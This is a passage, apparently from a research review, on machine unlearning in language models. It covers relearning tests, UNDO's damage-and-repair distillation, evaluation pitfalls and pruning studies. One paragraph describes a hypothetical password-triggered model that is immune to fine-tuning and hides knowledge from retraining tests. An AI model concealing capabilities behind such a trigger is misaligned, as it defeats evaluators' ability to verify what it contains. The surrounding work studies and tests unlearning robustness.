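Relearning may also have failed at the high learning rate because it further damaged the model. After six unlearning requests with gradient difference at 3×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B still scored 77.0% on the forget set and 37.8% on GSM8K. Relearning on the forget set then reduced these scores to 61.6% and 7.3%. Training on a text shouldn't make a model worse at that text, so the learning rate was most likely too high for relearning. The paper's tables list each relearning run under the rate used for unlearning, which suggests that both used the same rate. Lee and colleagues guard against this problem by relearning at several rates.

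Four other methods provide the best evidence in the study that heavy damage can affect the targeted knowledge more than the rest. At the high rate, they reduced Yi-6B's scores to between 1.6% and 7.9% on the forget set and between 4.8% and 18.4% on the retain set. After relearning, RMU's model scored 56.8% on the retain set (87% of the original score) but 45.5% on the forget set (58% of the original). The other three showed the same imbalance, to different degrees. These models were working again, so general incapacity doesn't explain why the forget set recovered less. The missing knowledge may have been removed, or it may have needed more training than the rest because all four methods target the forget set.

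### A case of targeted and apparently lasting loss

Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to come close to irreversible forgetting without a general collapse. They used WAGLE to estimate which weights matter most for the forget set, then applied gradient difference to those weights only. After fifty requests at 4×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B scored 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set. Relearning on unrelated data raised these scores only to 31.5% and 53.5%. Results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B were similar, with a smaller initial drop.

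However, Xu and colleagues never relearned these models on the forget set. They used unrelated data or, in one run, retain data amounting to half the number of requests. Unrelated data 30% of the size of the forget set had restored only 6.5% accuracy on the collapsed Yi-6B model in the table above, although that model's knowledge was recoverable. The mean PCA distance also points to suppression, since it was 26.0 for the WAGLE model, lower than the 31.7 from which the Yi-6B model recovered. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

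### The same behavior from different weights

Lee and colleagues damaged models on purpose and then repaired them, so the models would not stay collapsed. They added the damage because of an experiment on undamaged models.

They trained a small language model, with about 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the knowledge to remove. They trained a second model of the same design, the never-taught model, on only the English. They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. The never-taught model was the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

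Both students ended up with outputs almost identical to those of the teacher, which had never seen Korean, on both English and Korean text. Judged by its behavior, the bilingual student had unlearned Korean perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. They got the same result with a larger model that had learned arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

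The students had the same outputs and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something that remained in the weights after distillation. Testing only the models' answers could not have revealed it. The training in Korean can't explain the difference, since the never-taught model received the same training.

A real developer has no never-taught model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning by gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to give every token equal probability on forget-set text. The students that started from random weights were again much slower to relearn than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slow as the never-taught model. Lee and colleagues compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the student never learns it.

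The protection depends on how well the teacher's outputs hide the knowledge. The arithmetic teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU teacher's student relearned faster. In another experiment, which aimed to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Distilling on harmless text can also leak information, because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, not only the correct one. For example, a teacher that has learned that a company has data centers in two cities may assign some probability to both when processing a sentence about one of them. Starting the student from random weights reduces the mutual information to zero, but training it to copy a teacher that still holds the knowledge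 can raise it again.

### Damage followed by repair

Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether less damage would do, and their method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) makes the amount adjustable. They first suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. They keep this model as the teacher and make a damaged copy of it with the formula

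θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

Here N is a set of random weights like those training normally starts from, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. The copy is undamaged at α = 0 and a completely fresh model at α = 1 and β = 1. The main comparisons use α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random one. The damage affects the whole network, regardless of what each part does. Finally, they repair the copy by distillation from the teacher until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

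To measure the effect, they compare performance on the forgotten subject after relearning:

Robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_never-taught − P_unlearned)

Suppose that after relearning, a model with ordinary unlearning gets 90% of multiplication problems right, a never-taught model gets 50%, and an UNDO model gets 70%. The UNDO model's robustness is (70 − 90)/(50 − 90), or 0.5. A value of 0 means damage and repair made the model no more resistant to relearning than ordinary unlearning did, and a value of 1 means the model relearns no better than the never-taught model learns.

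Robustness rose with α in both tasks. For Korean, the increase was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, relearning became meaningfully harder only when α was at least 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and values well below 1 often worked as well as or better than full-strength noise. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the never-taught model.

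These experiments give the best support for the view that damage can remove knowledge. The repaired models worked, so collapse doesn't explain their slow relearning, and the outcome depended on the amount of damage. But the experiments tested broad skills. Lee and colleagues did not run RTT, and slow relearning of Korean as a whole doesn't rule out that some Korean facts survived.

### Why neither damage nor repair is enough

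The experiment with the bilingual student tested repair without damage. Distillation from a perfect teacher left the old knowledge in place because the model didn't have to rebuild itself to match the teacher. It could just change how it used its existing weights, and relearning easily reversed that change. Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with UNDIAL, an unlearning method that uses distillation but doesn't damage the network first, and UNDO resisted relearning better.

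There is no equally direct test of damage without repair. Lee and colleagues do not report taking a damaged model straight to relearning, without repair, to test whether the knowledge has gone. But their formula shows that damage alone can destroy a model's performance without removing any knowledge. When β is 0, the formula adds no noise and shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Lee and colleagues did this to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about two billion weights. With α = 0.6, it scored 25% on MMLU even after an attempt at repair, which is no better than guessing. But before the repair, anyone could have restored the model by multiplying every weight by 2.5, because shrinking the weights leaves their mutual information with every fact unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

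Adding noise destroys some information, but with a β of 0.1 the old weights still dominate the mixture, so most of the removal in UNDO probably happens during the repair. On this account, the damage makes all the old knowledge hard to use, and the repair restores only what the network can relearn from a teacher that shows no sign of the targeted knowledge. If the repair used the original training data, which includes the targeted texts, it would bring back the targeted knowledge with the rest.

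A small amount of damage can even help relearning. In some of their tests, Lee and colleagues slightly shrank and perturbed the weights (α = 0.05) before relearning began. Models protected by RepNoise had resisted other forms of relearning fairly well but were much more vulnerable to this one. The damage presumably disturbed whatever was suppressing the knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

Some researchers add noise during unlearning without this kind of repair. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) tested this on facts about fictional authors. Adding noise while fine-tuning all the weights lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.084 to 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap measures outputs, and it was already close to zero without the noise, so the drop is weak evidence of what the weights still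 contain.

### What the repair costs

At its strongest setting, UNDO took 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain the small models from scratch. Its main advantage over retraining was that it required labeling only about 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on the hazardous-knowledge questions in WMDP, using Gemma-2-2B. They chose mild damage, with α = 0.25 and no noise. These models were harder to retrain on biology and computer security than models with ordinary unlearning alone, but they scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Considering both retraining resistance and MMLU scores, UNDO did about as well as other methods designed to resist relearning, though it had clearly beaten them on Korean and arithmetic.

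The reason they give is a lack of repair. Gemma-2-2B had trained on two trillion tokens, and they could afford to distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. Stronger damage was out of the question at this budget, as its MMLU scores after repair show:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The small models recovered from an α of 0.6, but the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. For Gemma-2-2B, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. This also matters for the lasting collapses of Yi-6B, because a damaged model can stay at the level of guessing after a short repair and still recover after a long one. Failure to recover in a brief round of relearning is therefore weak evidence that the damage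 is permanent.

In a reply to Lee and colleagues' online summary of their work, Fabien Roger objected that UNDO needs about 30% of the computation of training from scratch to reach even 50% robustness. Roger had hoped for nearly complete robustness at 1%. Lee and colleagues answered that their relearning test was extremely severe, since even the never-taught model reached 50% accuracy on multiplication and division in it, and that developers who already distill their models for other reasons would need little extra computation. They had also tried adding the noise in several smaller steps, but adding it all at once allowed faster repair for the same gain in robustness.

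Bruce Lee, the first author, thinks the high cost is unavoidable. In a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee argues that a network doesn't store each ability in a separate place. It learns weights that are useful for many predictions at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of the structure that supports the others. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage, though damage doesn't guarantee it, and the amount needed depends on the model's size, how long it was trained and the ability in question. The experiments show that more damage, followed by repair, makes relearning harder, but they don't show that every less destructive method must fail. The method of Xiao and colleagues that allowed little recovery with little general damage may be an exception, if it did more than suppress the facts.

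Roger suspects that much less damage would be enough if it were aimed at the right weights. Lee and colleagues agree that this is promising, but expect its success to depend on how broad the targeted knowledge is and how widely it is spread across the network. A single fact may sit in a small part of the network, where a little noise could destroy it. But an ability such as deception relies on many others, including working out what is true and what someone else believes, so noise aimed at it would probably damage those too.

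## The view that recovery tests cannot settle the question

Retraining experiments supply most of the evidence for both of the views above. People who think knowledge survives a collapse point to answers that came back, and people who think damage can remove knowledge point to slow relearning. Both sides assume that retraining measures what a model's weights contain. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute this assumption. Their argument has four steps:

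1. Recovered answers show that knowledge survived only if they came from the model's weights and not from the test.
2. Fine-tuning can teach a model new things, and so can a prompt that an algorithm has optimized to draw out answers.
3. The same model can seem to have kept or lost its knowledge, depending on the format of the questions.
4. Recovery tests may therefore overstate or understate what an unlearned model still contains.

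This is not a defense of unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude only that the existing tests leave the matter open.

### Whether the test teaches the answers

A 2024 experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues cite, shows why people trust retraining. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set, which could hardly teach a model that much biology, raised it to 62.4%.

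But larger retraining sets may teach more, especially if the retain and forget data have something in common. Feng and colleagues tested for this on TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. They generated ten multiple-choice questions per author and chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, which therefore could not know the answers. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the remaining ones, although these were about different people. The model had no knowledge to recover, so the fine-tuning must have taught it something useful. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the data; for instance, the correct options may share a style.

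They make the same criticism of optimized prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used an algorithm to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed in front of a biology question, made the unlearned model more likely to answer it. Accuracy reached nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare the information in those answers with the information the string could hold:

Answers: 1,300 questions × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

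String: 100 tokens × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The string is long enough to contain the answers itself, but the algorithm used fewer than ten samples, so it had no obvious source for the other answers.

In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the biology test until it had memorized the answers. They then used that copy and seven of the questions to optimize a string. With the string in front of each question, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from the copy to the original, as they conclude, or it may have helped the original use what it already knew.

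RTT avoids the re-teaching problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining facts don't help it guess. When Deeb and Roger ran it on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, the best score was 31.2%. Part of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing is probably luck, because RTT tries six learning rates, tests the model after each of six passes through the data, and keeps the highest score.

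This check covers only the birthdays. The other datasets contain real facts, and nobody has a version of Llama 3 8B that never learned them, so the independence of those facts depends on careful selection. For WMDP, Deeb and Roger inspected the most similar remaining pairs by hand. Real facts are also linked to knowledge outside the forget set. Someone who remembers that Franco died in 1975 can work out when Juan Carlos became king, and a retrained model might do the same even if that date had been removed from it. Such inference could explain some recovered answers, but it is unlikely to explain recovery rates of at least 88% on three datasets.

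### A never-taught model as a control

Where facts are not independent, researchers can give the same retraining to a model that was never taught the targeted knowledge. Its improvement shows how much a model learns from the retraining data alone, and any further improvement in the unlearned model must come from something that unlearning left behind. When Lee and colleagues used this control, the bilingual student kept its advantage over the never-taught model at every learning rate they tried.

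Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, apply the control to TOFU. They retrain unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors, test them on others, and put a model that never saw any of these authors through identical training. An answer counts as revived if its overlap with the correct answer was less than half of the original model's score before retraining and at least half afterwards. They then calculate

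Excess revival = (share revived in the unlearned model) − (share revived in the never-taught model)

The subtraction removes honest learning, including whatever the model picks up from the patterns that Feng and colleagues found in TOFU.

Song and colleagues also test unlearned models without retraining them. They give the model a question that points to a forgotten author, translate the activations in its middle and later layers into words, and check whether part of the author's name is among the ten best-supported tokens. They count only cases in which the model doesn't give the name in its answer. In 85% of 398 publicly released unlearned models, the names appeared among these tokens more often than in the never-taught model, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. Models with higher scores on this test also recovered faster and further in retraining, although the test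 could not predict which facts would return. If recovery were only re-teaching, a measurement taken before any retraining should not predict it.

The results of such comparisons vary with the data. *UNO* (2025), which studies image generators, found that every unlearned model trained on the CelebA face dataset regained the forgotten attribute more readily than a model retrained without it, but other datasets gave very different results. The control can also require a lot of computation. TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, so a never-taught model requires only another round of fine-tuning, but for facts learned in pretraining, someone would have to repeat the pretraining.

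### How the format of a question changes the result

There are at least two ways to decide which option a model has chosen in a multiple-choice question. One is to take the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability. The other is to compare the probabilities of the answers' full texts, using

Score(a) = (1/|a|)·log P(a | question)

where |a| is the length of answer a in tokens. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model restored its original accuracy on WMDP biology if they looked at the letters. If they scored the texts, it often did not, particularly after NPO. With an optimized string in the prompt, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

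The format of the retraining data also affects the results of recovery tests. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from running text, and retrained each on both kinds of data. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know which format the developers used could therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

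Even the ranking of unlearning methods can change with the answer format. Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could be and still make the model produce the right answer, and counted short prompts as successes. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When the letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, both lowered it greatly. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still lowered the success rate, but NPO raised it above that of the original model. They recommend that researchers report results in several formats and state how much information a test could have put into the model.

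Success in one test format is stronger evidence about what the weights contain than failure in another. If a model answers multiple-choice questions about independent facts correctly far more often than chance, and a model given the same training but never taught the facts does not, then the first model's weights carry information about the answers, even if it can't write them out. Feng and colleagues take a similar view of tests for memorized text, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present and a negative one is inconclusive. Format effects are a bigger problem for anyone who concludes from a single test that knowledge has been removed.

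### The Random Birthdays result

A test that always recovered the knowledge could not distinguish removal from suppression. RTT recovered little on just one dataset, the invented birthdays, and this result became known only because of a reviewer's question.

The dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs random names with random birth years ("Aidan Li was born in 1965"). No model could have learned these pairings in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. They then applied unlearning and RTT. In the first version of their study, RTT recovered the birth years, just as it recovered the facts from pretraining.

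A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger had unintentionally given a few names more than one birthday. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. The recovery rate was now below 35% for gradient difference and for RIA, the method that trains on incorrect answers, but it was still high for RMU. They revised their conclusions and described the error in an appendix.

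A recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery, since guessing alone gives at least 25%. RTT can therefore give a negative result. RMU left the same birthdays recoverable, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the outcome.

The two methods that seem to have removed the birthdays did so without destroying the model's general performance, so that kind of damage is apparently not necessary for removal, at least for facts like these. But the episode also supports the skeptics, because a few duplicate names had been enough to reverse the result, and it is unclear why they had so much influence.

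### Why the birthdays were easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in two models that process both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented identities and landmarks that the models had learned through fine-tuning. With identical NPO settings, performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that unlearning affected knowledge of invented people more than knowledge of celebrities. Both studies measured only what the models could still answer, so they show that the invented material was easier to forget but don't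 establish that it was removed.

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. If the knowledge came from fine-tuning, it is possible to forget it at no cost, by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge they prove, under certain assumptions, that

Loss of other knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

where γ is the required drop in the score on the targeted knowledge and μ, K and ε₀ are constants. The proof doesn't show that an unlearning method will find its way back to the earlier weights, only that a solution without side effects exists.

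Another possible explanation is that the birthdays are random. Nothing connects one person's birth year to another's, so the model has to memorize each one separately, and such isolated memories may be easier to erase. When a reader suggested this online, Roger found it plausible but pointed out that the exact years of historical events also seem fairly isolated. If isolation were the explanation, the results for the Years dataset should have fallen between those for the birthdays and those for the more connected facts in WMDP and MMLU, but they were similar to the WMDP and MMLU results.

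Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation either. Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, yet most of the unlearned models that Song and colleagues examined still had traces of the forgotten authors. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, so its facts are less isolated than the invented birthdays, which only link a name to a year. Mixing those birthdays into a pretraining corpus would help separate the two explanations.

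### How surviving knowledge can escape the tests

Unlearning may also have hidden the birthdays in a way that RTT could not undo. If it hid each fact separately, for instance in different layers, retraining on T might leave the facts in V hidden. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit and built a model to test how serious it is.

They taught Llama 3 8B the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model could not do well on both sets by suppressing birthday answers in general. Accuracy was then 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. RTT quickly raised forget-set accuracy to 83%.

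RTT can therefore recover birthdays that are certainly present, even when the model selectively suppresses them. This makes it more likely that the low recovery in the main experiment is due to removal. However, all the suppression in this model was in the later layers, and RTT might recover less if the suppression were arranged differently.

Methods such as RepNoise aim to make a model resist fine-tuning, and they could defeat any retraining test that doesn't try enough settings. Another such method, Tampering Attack Resistance, is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. Roger describes a worst case in which a developer makes a model immune to fine-tuning and has it reveal the knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password. RTT would find nothing, although anyone with the password could obtain the facts. Roger doubts that a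 developer can make a model immune to fine-tuning by someone with full access to the weights, because even small changes to the fine-tuning tend to defeat the protection.

The choice of retraining data can also hide surviving knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names. They retrained the model either on other facts about the same authors or on questions that asked for different authors' names with the same wording. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on facts about the same authors recovered no names, however long it continued. Retraining on the similarly worded questions recovered the names after a few updates. An experimenter who had tried only facts about the same authors might have concluded that the names were gone.

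Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can rise and then fall during retraining, so a single test at the end may miss the peak. They reran an earlier comparison in which text about Harry Potter had seemed better than filler text at reviving forgotten Harry Potter trivia. The datasets differed in size, so the models had received different numbers of updates. When they trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best score during retraining, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text did about as well as the Harry Potter text.

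Retraining may be the wrong kind of test. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the usual relearning tests failed to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers, even though those classes still formed clusters in the network's internal features. A test that exploited the clusters, using a few images from the forgotten classes, recovered the classes.

### Whether a precise gap could refill itself

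The opposite objection is that retraining tests might indicate suppression even when the knowledge had been perfectly removed. A reader of Roger's online summary imagined someone cutting all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a model with a magical scalpel. This might leave a gap of exactly the right shape, so that retraining the model on a few facts about Harry Potter would let it recover all the others.

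Roger replied that such a gap would offer little protection, since a person misusing the model, or a model with harmful aims, might work out the facts from it. For example, if an editing tool replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the replacements and recover the originals. The definition of removal by mutual information supports this reply, because if the shape of the gap depends on what the facts were, the weights still carry information about them.

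The objection is stronger against tests that measure how fast a model relearns a broad skill. The bilingual student may have relearned Korean quickly because it retained general mechanisms for handling a second language, rather than particular Korean words. The never-taught model lacks both, so comparing the two models can't show which survived. In RTT, general mechanisms are not enough, because they can't supply a fact such as when Aidan Li was born.

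### Which problems get worse when a model has collapsed

Re-teaching is a more serious concern after a collapse because the model needs more training before it can answer anything. Five samples were enough to revive the working model that Łucki and colleagues tested, but the collapsed Yi-6B needed far more data, and more data gives a model more chances to learn answers anew or pick up clues. Testing on facts independent of the retraining data avoids this problem, so the dates RTT recovered from RMU models at chance level are still good evidence that the knowledge survived.

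A never-taught model is also a less suitable control for a collapsed model, because it can already use language while the collapsed model has to relearn it. This handicap could hide any advantage the collapsed model gets from surviving knowledge. A fairer comparison would first put the never-taught model through the same unlearning procedure, so that both models start retraining with similar damage.

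Question format also matters more once a model's general performance has collapsed. The LLMU model that could no longer hold a conversation still answered most multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly. A test that required written answers would have missed nearly all of that knowledge.

The most likely error when testing a collapsed model is to stop retraining too soon. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained every version of Llama 3.1 8B at a single learning rate, near the low end of the usual range. Versions that unlearning had clearly changed but not collapsed regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points on the targeted questions, while the collapsed ones barely improved. Giving every version the same amount of retraining makes the methods comparable, but a collapsed model may use all of it to relearn how to answer questions.

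## What happens to knowledge when parts of a network are deleted or made coarser

Engineers often delete some of a language model's weights (pruning) or store each weight with fewer digits (quantization) to make the model cheaper to run. The resulting damage usually isn't directed at any subject, so it tests fairly directly whether facts or general abilities go first. Pruning also destroys information more thoroughly than most unlearning does. A weight set to zero retains almost no information about its old value, whereas UNDO mixes noise with part of the old weight.

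### Deleting scattered weights

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights each in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. Their pruning program goes through a model layer by layer, deleting the weights whose removal changes the layer's output least and adjusting the remaining weights to compensate.

They then compared several kinds of task. In closed-book questions, the model has to answer from memory. Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Overriding questions come with a passage that gives an invented answer, and the model has to repeat the invention, so its memory of the real fact is no help. In the labeling tasks, the model sees 32 rows of four numbers, each with a label, and has to label a new row by the same rule. The table shows how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of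 its original value:

| Task | Weights deleted |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (two datasets) | 30%, 40% |
| Open-book questions (two datasets) | 50%, 60% |
| Overriding questions | 70% |
| Labeling by a rule (three kinds of rule) | 60%, 60%, 70% |

Factual recall declined first. After pruning, one model did 9.7% better on questions where the passage contradicted the real answer, perhaps because it remembered the real answer less well and so relied more on the passage.

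The same pattern appeared in models that were small from the start. Replacing a model of 30 billion weights with one of 13 billion from the same family lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but on open-book questions even a model of 6.7 billion lost no more than 5%. The pruning program is therefore unlikely to explain why fact recall declines first. Jin and colleagues suggest that the weights needed for storing facts grow with the number of independent facts, while a small, general mechanism may be enough for learning from examples in the prompt. They did not retrain the pruned models, so their results show when the models stopped giving the facts, which may be earlier than when the weights lost them.

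### Deleting whole layers

Removing entire layers gives a different order. Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives, so the final activations are a sum:

x_final = x_input + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

where f₁ to f_L are the contributions of the L layers. If a layer contributes little, the model may manage without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, which was usually in the later part of the network. They cut the block out, joined the two ends and repaired the join by fine-tuning the model briefly on ordinary web text.

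Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely changed until they had removed about half the layers of the Llama 2 models, 35% of Mistral 7B, 25% of Phi-2 or 20% of the Qwen models. Beyond that point, the scores dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, got worse with any amount of pruning. They concluded that the early layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while later layers matter more for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

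Later studies support the point about arithmetic. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer from a model with seven or eight billion weights can sharply reduce its mathematics and programming scores, while its ability to summarize news articles stays largely the same. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also finds that mathematical reasoning depends heavily on the middle and later layers.

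The abrupt drop in MMLU scores looks like a loss of knowledge, and Gromov and colleagues describe it as one. But after the brief repair, their models could predict web text almost as well as before, even with so many layers removed that they were guessing on MMLU. This is the opposite of the usual collapse in unlearning, because the models recovered on the general measure but not on the knowledge test.

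Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for such drops in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They tracked how a model's preference among multiple-choice options develops from layer to layer. In the early layers, which they call the Silent Phase, the model can't yet identify the right answer. It then switches quite suddenly to a Decisive Phase, in which the right answer emerges. Pruning layers in the Decisive Phase had little effect, but pruning layers in the Silent Phase made performance collapse immediately, because the switch never took place. If they are right, a pruned model could still contain many of the facts but be unable to use them to choose an answer. RTT would help to decide between the two explanations.

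### Deleting what the model uses for memorized text

A more selective kind of pruning separates memorized passages from most other abilities. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weights of a layer into components and estimated how much each one matters to the model's predictions on average. If W is a matrix of weights, they write

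W = Σ Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the score of each component given by λᵢ·μⱼ

Here uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, vⱼ is a direction in its input, and Cᵢⱼ is the size of the component. The factor μⱼ measures how strongly typical texts activate the input direction, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the output direction. Components that many texts use get high scores. A component that serves a single memorized passage gets a low score, even if it is vital to that passage, because it hardly affects anything else.

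They deleted the low-scoring components from three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized passages from its training data; afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 19.0 to 22.8. The other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
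|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming the heads of companies but changed little for common facts, such as the largest city in a country. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original to reach 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

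The edit did not need a forget set, although Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to change. They do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, compared selective and random damage directly. They pruned attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, they selected 374 of the 1,024 heads that the model could lose without predicting Wikipedia text less well. They also removed 374 heads at random and averaged the results of five such runs. They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 20,000 memorized passages and counted how often the models reproduced the next 32:

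| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Perplexity | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 | 20,000 |
| Selected heads removed | 6.7 | 3,500 |
| Random heads removed | 17.2 | 4,751 |

Random pruning did far more damage to general performance but left more of the memorized text intact. The same was true in ten of the twelve comparisons on two Pythia models, though some of the differences were small.

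Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report a more extreme result for GPT-2-XL, an older model. Removing 729 of its 1,200 attention heads at random raised its perplexity from 10 to 147, but the model still reproduced 330 of 5,540 passages. However, the paper gives the same counts for a run that removed only 558 heads, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake. They also warn against reading much into low counts from models as badly impaired as this one.

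### What goes first

The studies agree that deleting scattered weights or rarely used components impairs a model's recall from memory before it impairs its ability to read answers from a supplied passage. They also agree that arithmetic is fragile, whether the damage is to whole layers or to rarely used components.

Studies disagree about whether facts outlast general ability when a model is damaged. Jin and colleagues found that facts go first, while Gromov and colleagues found that they survive long after reasoning has begun to decline. The results conflict partly because the studies measured different general abilities. Models can still copy an answer out of a passage after a lot of damage, but they lose arithmetic after very little, so facts look fragile compared with copying and robust compared with arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues tested both, and their edit harmed factual recall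 more than copying but less than arithmetic.

The studies also measured knowledge differently. Jin and colleagues required the model to write the exact answer, while MMLU is multiple choice. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested how much this matters, using questions that a model could answer both ways before pruning. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from a list. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) traces the difference to the last step, in which the model turns its activations into probabilities for the next token. Pruning disturbs these probabilities more than it disturbs the activations.

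Some pruned models produce the right answer but then keep generating text. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) counts these answers as correct, but a test that compared the whole output with the correct answer would mark them wrong. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), pruned models repeated their reasoning instead of giving a final answer. When given a correct chain of reasoning, they still assigned the stopping token a much higher probability at the proper place than earlier in the text. This difference shrank only under severe pruning, when 70% of the weights were removed.

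The multiple-choice format doesn't fully explain why MMLU scores stayed fairly flat when Gromov and colleagues removed layers, though. HellaSwag is also multiple choice, and scores on it fell as soon as they removed any layers. MMLU scores also stayed fairly flat when they had the model write out its reasoning before answering.

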